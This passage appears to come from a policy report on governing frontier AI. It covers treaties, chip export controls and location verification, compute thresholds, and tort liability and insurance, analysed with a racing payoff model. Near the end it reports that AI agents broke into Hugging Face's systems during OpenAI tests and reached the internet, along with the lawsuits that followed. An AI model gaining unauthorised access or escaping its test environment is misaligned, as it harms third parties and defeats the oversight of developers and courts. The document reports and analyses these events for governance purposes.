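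Under the MIRI draft, both countries would face the same limits on new training, but American companies would keep the better models they already had. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks. Each side could therefore see the treaty as a concession to the other. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which might appeal to China because the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips. But the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

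Wagman's warning signs might be easier for Beijing to accept. The country in front would usually be the first to reach them and have to slow down, which would give the other a chance to catch up. Washington might reject them for that reason.

The Trump administration does not want to slow down AI development. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration's position is not entirely consistent, because Trump also said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

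Some Americans say they would accept a slowdown once the US lead was large enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She thinks the hesitation comes more from anxiety about losing to China than from measured capabilities. If so, the policy has no threshold at which a slowdown would begin, however large the lead grows.

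An agreement could make such a number unnecessary, because it would slow China as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without an agreement would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger.

The payoff table suggests that a treaty matters most when leaders are worried enough to want both sides to stop, but not enough to stop alone. Leaders who fear a catastrophe more than that would hold back without a treaty, and those who see no danger would have little reason to sign one.

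### Leaving the agreement

A state could also sign, comply for years and then withdraw when it thought it could win. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea, once a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, later acquired nuclear weapons. They also accept that leaders who feared a secret project elsewhere might be tempted to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

Scher and colleagues' answer is to halt development early, so that a state that left the agreement would still have a long way to go and the others would have time to respond. The draft weakens this protection by letting countries keep their existing AI chips for permitted uses. They say a country could need a decade or more to rebuild if its chips and the factories that make them were dismantled, but they chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of current AI.

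Timing is harder for a pact like Wagman's, which lets development continue until the warning signs appear. By then the leading state might be close enough to a decisive advantage to consider leaving the pact worthwhile. An earlier halt would give the other states more warning if one left, but governments would have to accept it while the danger was less obvious.

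## Could control over computing hardware fill the role?

An agreement between states needs a way to see and stop large training runs, and control over the chips used for training could provide both. Control over chips could also be useful without an agreement. The US government can't tell a Chinese company how to train its models, but it has some say over whether the company gets American chips.

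Compute governance provides two of Ashby's four conditions, a means of action and a way to observe. It provides no goal and only part of a process model, because the number of chips a developer owns doesn't reliably predict how dangerous its next system will be. Someone still has to choose the safety constraint and decide when a developer has broken it. Compute governance therefore seems to be a tool for a controller rather than a controller itself, unless the hardware could enforce a limit with nobody in charge.

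### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for governing AI through chips. Large training runs are fairly easy to detect because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are also physical objects, so suppliers can withhold them. It is much harder to restrict access to data, algorithms or trained models, because people can copy them.

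Computing power is also easy to count, in chips or operations. A few companies dominate its supply chain, including chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let governments track who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. A government would still have to decide what to use these abilities for. It could use the same chip licences to hold every developer to a safe pace or to slow down only its rivals.

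### Could the hardware enforce a limit by itself?

A chip might work like the interlock on the chemical reactor's valves, by blocking its own use in any training run above a fixed size.

The reactor's designers could have fitted the interlock once and left it alone, because the chemistry wasn't going to change. Someone would have to keep lowering a limit on AI computation, because improved training methods reduce the computation needed to produce a dangerous system. Whoever did this would need the authority to lower the limit on every developer's chips, and would therefore be the controller, with the chips as equipment.

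| Mechanism | What it supplies | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Action: withholding chips from a buyer | The US Commerce Department |
| Location checks | Observation: where a chip is | Nvidia now, and the Commerce Department if Congress passes a pending bill |
| Checks by cloud providers | Observation of who is renting chips, and a duty to get a licence for some customers | The Commerce Department |
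| Compute thresholds | A trigger for other rules | Whoever writes the rule |
| Verification of training runs | Observation: what the chips computed | Nobody yet |

### Export licences

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip abroad applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences to send chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review.

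Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and they may ship no more than half as many units to China as to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. The conditions in the rule's summary protect American supply and keep chips away from prohibited users, but none concerns how carefully the buyer trains its models. The rule's stated purpose is to maintain American technological superiority.

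*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Beijing then restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, leaving about 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong.

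Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, CBS News reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Washington still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. At the start of December 2026, American policy still allowed some H200 sales, but Nvidia planned none. The American and Chinese governments had both restricted this supply of chips for reasons other than making training safer.

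A licence also covers only declared sales. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found restricted Nvidia chips still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Nvidia says the diversion that authorities and the press have found is insignificant.

Enforcement can be slow even when officials have a suspect. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added the company to its list of restricted buyers on 23 November 2026. (Megaspeed says it complies with export rules.)

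### Finding a chip after the sale

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a regulator could check where a chip has gone. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip between the server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so if the server gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres.

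The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device near the server. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key. The method also cannot track a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, and much of the smuggling happens on the way to a data centre.

Estimates of how soon this could work have become more optimistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but estimates that it would take two to four years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) include it among methods that could be in place in about a year. They rate it as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

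They would combine it with inspections, which have their own weaknesses. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials and test whether the equipment runs.

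Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already locate the company's chips. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, noted that customers could decline the original version, which made it a poor defence against smuggling. Nvidia now says it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

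Congress may soon make some kind of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

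Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put the bill in the annual defence package. Two related bills would go in with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of them was law yet, and the White House had not endorsed them as of 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland says the AI Overwatch Act's ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent.

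Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act will give officials more feedback than power. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that it would let them locate a diverted chip but not disable it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes bill text saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. Whoever issued those licences could cut off a developer that already had its chips, which no export licence can do.

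### Chips for rent

A developer can rent chips from a data centre in another country instead of owning them. On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls this way. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains how the rule works.

Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, a supplier must find out who will use them. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that companies headquartered in China or another restricted country will get more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. If the data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier counts as having known of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. The data centre must also get permission if it takes on such a customer after the chips are installed.

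This gives Washington some control over how foreign companies use chips after a sale, but the legal basis for that control is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had pushed for a new law on remote access.

The threshold is also fairly generous. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that it equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Suppose each of those can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that. Together they would carry out about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day, and would need about five months for the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A Chinese developer could rent that much without triggering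 the new threshold. (An older control already applies if it is the data centre's main remote user.)

The rule has a bigger gap as a safety measure because it covers only customers from restricted countries. An American developer could rent a thousand times as many chips without triggering it.

### Thresholds that wear out

The rule on rented chips limits computing capacity, while other rules set thresholds by the total number of operations in a training run. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

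The total number of operations is a convenient measure because a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need 10²⁶/*g*² in two years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
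|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. Nobody can measure this rate directly, because the models researchers compare also differ in size and training data, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. The rows for factors of two and six show how much an error would matter. If the true factor were six instead of three, the computation needed after two years would be a quarter of what the regulator expected.

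The 750 rented chips would take about 14 months to carry out 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but only about three and a half months to carry out 2.8 × 10²⁴. At the faster rate, a number of chips that looks harmless today could, two years from now, reproduce a capability that currently requires one of the largest training runs.

A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold regularly, as the MIRI draft treaty would allow. The regulator then has to cover more developers, including some whose work isn't dangerous, and needs a good estimate of how fast algorithms are improving. The companies know the most about that and have commercial reasons not to share it.

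### Checking a declared training run

Suppose a developer tells an inspector that a run used 10,000 chips for 30 days. Even if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the limit is 10²⁶, the inspector can clear the run by counting the chips and checking the dates, without seeing any code.

Counting chips isn't enough when the most they could compute is above the limit, because the developer might have used them to train one large model, train many small ones or answer customers' questions all month. The inspector then needs a trustworthy record of what the chips computed, and has to know that the developer wasn't using other chips elsewhere.

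That kind of record is much further from ready than location checks. Baker, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as through whistleblower programmes. The overlap helps because a cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. But the researchers say states could not be confident in the results without significant progress on the research problems they list.

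Some of the work may require new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that H100 chips appear to have protection against reinstalling older, less secure firmware, but that this protection probably isn't secure enough. A better design would not fix chips that developers already own.

In the nearer term, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, a method they rate as moderately effective. They stress that all their methods only detect violations, so someone still has to investigate and act.

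### What a hardware limit could do to the race

In the earlier payoff table, a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time and gains 10 by going fast. Part of that advantage might come from using the time it saves on precautions for a bigger training run. If a hardware limit held both developers to the same size of run, rushing would help less.

Suppose the limit cuts a fast developer's chance of beating a careful rival to 68%. Against a careful rival, a developer then expects 48 from going fast (68 from the lead minus 20 for the added risk) and 50 from being careful. Against a fast rival, it expects 10 from going fast and 12 from being careful. Each developer therefore does better by being careful whatever the other does, so no fines are needed.

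The dividing line is still 70%, so both developers would keep racing under a slightly looser limit that left the chance at 72%. Nobody knows the real figure for any pair of companies. The chance would also rise again if a fast developer found more efficient algorithms or hid extra chips, so someone would need to monitor and adjust the limit.

### Getting around the chips

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run and modify the model without repeating the original training, so controls on large training runs come too late for it. Those controls can still apply to the next model, which somebody has to train before publishing. Open weights are therefore a good reason to impose the check before training rather than at release. Hardware controls could also limit large-scale use, because running many copies of a model takes a lot of chips.

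Developers might also spread a run over many sites. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres, staying below the American threshold at every site while using more than nine times the permitted amount in total. The November rule counts linked data centres together, so this would still need a licence. But each provider might know only about its own 700 chips, and only the developer might know the total. A regulator could require every provider to report its large customers and add up the figures. Splitting a run also slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between sites are slower than those within one.

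A domestic Chinese chip industry would be harder to deal with. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS, and Beijing is steering Chinese companies toward domestic processors. If China could make enough good chips itself, Washington would lose its control over the supply and much of its ability to count the chips.

The Match Act is meant to delay this by restricting the machines that Chinese chipmakers need, which come from a few firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Its sponsors have softened it, so those firms would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where the earlier version would have banned them from doing so. Restrictions may delay China by several years, but they also give it a stronger reason to build an industry that they can't affect. American influence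 through chips looks more like a temporary advantage than a permanent top-level control.

### A control that belongs to one of the rivals

Export controls could reduce the danger if they slowed a reckless developer or gave the leader enough time to be careful. In the payoff table, though, handicapping a developer doesn't necessarily weaken the incentive to race.

Suppose export controls reduce developer B's chance of winning by 15 percentage points in every case. When both make the same choice, A now wins 65% of the time and B 35%. Going fast alone raises B's chance to 65%, or A's to 95%. Each still gains 30 from the lead by going fast and loses 20 to the added risk, so both go fast as before. The controls make A more likely to win, but the race remains just as dangerous.

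A much larger handicap would end the race in this model. If A won at least 90% of the time whatever either developer did, going fast could improve either developer's chances by no more than 10 points, which isn't worth a loss of 20. This is the strongest argument for strict export controls, but it assumes that the United States can get that far ahead, that its developers then use the lead to be careful, and that China doesn't respond by valuing the lead more highly or by building its own chips.

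The US government might also use its control of chips to hold American and foreign developers to the same limits and inspections, which would make export policy more like a safety constraint. Foster's proposed operating licences might offer a way to do this in the United States. Abroad, they would mean asking Chinese companies to depend on chips that a rival government could switch off.

Avellar and Grunewald think checks developed for export controls could later help monitor an international agreement. A shared system would need governments on both sides to trust the monitoring devices and accept the same limit. The export rules in force at the end of 2026 meet neither condition, since American officials run them and their main target is China.

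## Could legal liability fill the role?

Courts can influence developers without a new agency, treaty or chip. If an AI system harms someone, the victim can sue, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort law, which covers such lawsuits, as America's current default mechanism for governing frontier AI.

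### How a lawsuit affects conduct in advance

In control terms, the court is the controller, damages are its control action, and the evidence at trial is its feedback. Damages work mainly through expectations, because a payment that a court orders in 2028 can't change a training run in 2026 unless the developer expected it. Insurers form a second control loop, which can act sooner because they charge premiums in advance and can charge a careless company more.

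How much a developer expects to pay depends partly on the legal rule. Under negligence, victims have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives blasting dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of activities subject to strict liability. He thinks the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

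The choice between negligence and strict liability matters when developers are racing. In a negligence case, the court usually looks for a specific precaution that the company skipped, and is less likely to ask whether the company should have trained the model at all. If nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, a developer could take every known precaution and still impose a large risk on the public. If harm followed, the developer might owe nothing under negligence law, but under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm caused by its decision to go ahead.

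A court can also award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. A legislature can require companies to carry enough insurance to pay for some minimum amount of harm.

### What a court can collect

In the earlier payoff table, a developer gained 10 by going fast and added a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it had to pay damages of *D* after a catastrophe, going fast would add 0.05*D* in expected damages, which exceeds the gain of 10 only when *D* is above 200. If the court can collect just 150 from the developer's assets and insurance, the expected damages are 7.5, and the developer still gains by going fast.

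Even 7.5 may be too high. If victims could prove who caused the catastrophe only half the time, the charge would fall to 3.75. The calculation also assumes that damages are added to the 400 that the developer would lose anyway. If the 400 includes the company itself, victims may have nothing left to collect.

Insurance also complicates this, because a payout from an insurer costs the developer only through its premium. Suppose 50 of the 150 is the developer's own money and the insurer would pay the other 100.

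| What the court can collect | Expected charge for going fast | Net gain from going fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in assets, no insurance | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 in assets, 100 in insurance at the same price for everyone | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 in assets, 100 in insurance that costs fast developers more | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 in assets, 200 in compulsory insurance that costs fast developers more | 12.5 | −2.5 |

Insurance at a flat price would help victims get paid, but it would not make the developer more careful. Insurance would stop the race in this example only if the developer had a large policy and the insurer could tell careful companies from careless ones.

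Damages also make going fast more expensive but don't prohibit it. If the lead were worth 200 instead of 100, a developer would gain 40 by going fast, and a court would have to collect more than 800 to make it unprofitable. Weil's essay in Noema magazine gives the more extreme case of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Past that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be.

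### Charging for the catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would be infeasible. He therefore wants courts to collect some of the money earlier, by adding punitive damages in cases where the harm was modest but the developer was also running a much larger risk.

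Suppose a fast developer has a 20% chance of causing a small accident, with harm of 1, that a careful developer would avoid. Ordinary compensation adds only 0.2 to the fast developer's expected liability. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the public 1,000, of which a court could collect 150. The uncollectable 850 has an expected cost of 42.5. To recover that from small accidents, which happen 20% of the time, a court would have to add 212.5 to each award.

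The developer couldn't pay all of this either. But a 20% chance of losing the 150 it can pay would cost it 30, which is three times what it gains by racing. (This treats the insured part as costing the developer its full value, through premiums that rise with the risk.)

American courts can't easily do this at present. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his argument, identifies two defects in current law. Victims have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are hard to get. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. With a punitive award of nine times the compensation, the small accident would cost the developer 10 in total and add 2 to its expected charge. Adding the 7.5 for the catastrophe brings the expected charge to 9.5, so racing would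 still be barely profitable.

Weil has since paired the idea with compulsory insurance. The notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026) describes a framework in which a developer would need more coverage as its models became more dangerous. Insurance may be hard to combine with punitive damages, though, because California doesn't allow insurers to pay them on a company's behalf.

### Fewer warnings, same danger

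Large penalties for small accidents could backfire if developers learned to prevent the small accidents but left a catastrophe just as likely. For example, a company might train its models not to break into other companies' servers during tests but fail to fix whatever caused the behavior, and everyone would lose a useful warning.

Weil accepts that this could happen. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The formula would give heavy weight to how much the larger risk falls along with the smaller one. If preventing the small accident did only a fifth as much to reduce the larger risk, for instance, a court might cut the 212.5 to 42.5.

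That seems right in principle, but it requires a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, its size and the effect of a precaution on both. AI researchers disagree about all of these. If the jury thought the chance was 0.5% instead of 5%, its award would be a tenth as large. Deterrence doesn't require much precision in this example. With an expected charge of 7.5 already in place, any payment above 12.5 for the small accident would stop the race. But overestimates could discourage useful and fairly safe work.

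Penalties also give developers more reason to keep quiet about accidents. OpenAI took four weeks to warn Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it, even though it faced no penalty on this scale. A penalty for near misses would probably need to come with a heavier one for concealment, and with some way for outsiders to discover what was concealed.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggest that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments put proper regulation in place. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He admits his proposals are controversial but says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the politics.

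One advantage of liability over a rulebook is that the developer chooses the precautions and usually knows most about which ones work. But this advantage depends on the developer believing that it might cause a catastrophe. A company that puts the chance at 0.1% will expect a charge of 0.15 where the public might expect 7.5. An insurer that thought the risk was higher could correct this through the premium.

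### Nuclear power and the effect of a cap

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, which could cause more damage than their owners or insurers could pay for, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current version, a large reactor's operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Liability is capped at the combined total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides on any further compensation.

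Critics have long called this cap a subsidy, since the operators don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. But *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that a cap can improve on unlimited liability if it is well above what the company could pay by itself and the company must insure up to it. In the example above, a cap of 250 with compulsory insurance would stop the race if the premium reflects the risk, but a cap of 150 would not.

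The same paper proposes a version for AI in which developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of critical accidents, up to a cap, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) also restricts the idea to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Making one party liable reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money, because they don't risk paying for the same accident through several policies.

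The Price-Anderson pool also gives each nuclear operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. This doesn't make an operator more careful with its own reactor, because the operator must pay for a competitor's accident however safely it runs its own plant. The pool also operates under a federal regulator that can shut a reactor down. Price-Anderson is therefore better evidence that insurance can support a controller than that it can replace one.

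### Insurers are cautious

Insurance works well when insurers can reward safer practice with lower premiums. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how this can turn good precautions into industry standards. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that insurers refused to cover could be in a similar position to one that had been refused a licence.

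For frontier AI, this would depend on insurers wanting to offer coverage. EconoFact explains that they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, said the insurance sector doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover model providers. In his view, insurers can't afford a mistake that causes many losses at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down on the same day, but thousands of businesses may be using the same faulty model.

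Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors that AI could cause catastrophic losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance didn't fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe.

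By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The filings show how worried insurers are, but not how many policies contain an exclusion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen up to 2025.

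An insurer also has no financial incentive to prevent losses above its policy limit, just as a company has none to prevent losses beyond the point of bankruptcy. If the policy pays at most 200, the insurer loses 200 whether the catastrophe costs 1,000 or a million.

### Which defects can be repaired

Liability gives courts a means of action and, once a case begins, an unusually strong way to get information, because they can compel a company to hand over internal documents. It is weaker on Ashby's other conditions. A court settles the dispute in front of it, and no court is responsible for the total risk from all developers, which can exceed what the public will accept even if every developer can afford the damages. Judges and juries also get their process model from the two sides' experts, who may disagree completely.

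Insurance and better rules could repair some of the other problems.

| Defect | Possible repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback arrives after the harm | Inspections by insurers and penalties for near misses | A catastrophe with no earlier warning |
| Victims can't prove the cause | Compulsory record-keeping, disclosure and presumptions in the victim's favour | Cases where nobody can trace the harm to one model |
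| Losses exceed the developer's assets | Compulsory cover and punitive damages in smaller cases | Losses above the policy limit |
| The developer is abroad | Claims against its importers or local assets | Developers with neither |

Liability would probably be hardest to enforce against foreign developers. An American court could order a Chinese company to pay damages, but if the company had no assets in the United States, the victims would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and no treaty obliges it to do so. If it refused, damages would restrain only the developers within the American court's reach, like the one-sided penalty in the payoff table.

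### New liability law in Europe and America

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. They still have to prove the defect and the causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court may also presume either point when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, people can claim against its importer or EU representative.

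For ordinary consumer harm, this partly solves the problems of proof and distance. But the directive compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it. It also applies only after a product is on the market or in service, which again excludes many accidents during internal testing.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims in fault-based cases through access to evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption of causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each member state's national law still governs those cases.

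California considered weakening liability in exchange for private oversight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early version of that bill would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. A version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would only have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care.

The law that the governor approved on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but doesn't require developers to hire one. Failing to meet one of the law's standards doesn't create liability by itself. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under those standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Audits could therefore give courts a better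 process model without automatically deciding the case in the developer's favor.

Members of Congress have proposed both increasing and reducing AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would give developers some immunity when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers disclose enough about how the models work.

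### Lawsuits after the agent intrusions

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff over the July attack, but it didn't sue. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A court can't begin a case itself, so it has no control action to take if the victim settles privately or gives up.

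The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September over a breach of Hugging Face by the company's agents. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST wasn't the target, so to show that it was injured, it says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the attack. The suit asks for an order against further unauthorised access and seeks no damages. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

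The case could test AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026 and stops developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a developer can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. The complaint alleges that agents had already reached the internet in May, and that OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. If that's right, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack on 10 July was unforeseeable. But the computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access, and AB 316 doesn't obviously settle whether an agent's knowledge counts as the company's.

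Other lawsuits ask for much broader orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that those states coordinated their suits but filed them separately, so different judges could impose different limits.

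In November a group of nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against all five companies to block further development of their most advanced models. The nonprofits call the companies' practices a public nuisance and allege, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

Such an order, called an injunction, avoids several of the problems with damages. A judge can issue one before a catastrophe, and its force doesn't depend on how much money the company has. An injunction in the November case would also put one controller above five competing developers, which might be enough for the same reason that one large US regulator might be.

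It would be a very ambitious use of nuisance law, and appeals could take years. The judge would also have to decide what is safe enough to resume, and then find someone to check. Florida's motion, which concerns only one company, was still pending in November. OpenAI responded that AI policies should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

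## Can competitors be kept safe without a controller above them?

Governments, treaties, chip controls and courts would all restrain developers from outside. Rivals can also restrain one another, which is called peer control below. The theory allows this. Leveson (2019) writes in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that "control" doesn't have to mean a rigid chain of command.

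Airlines, nuclear operators, banks and nuclear-armed states have had to manage shared dangers with a weak common authority above them or none, and some have done much better than others.

### Airlines and the right to land

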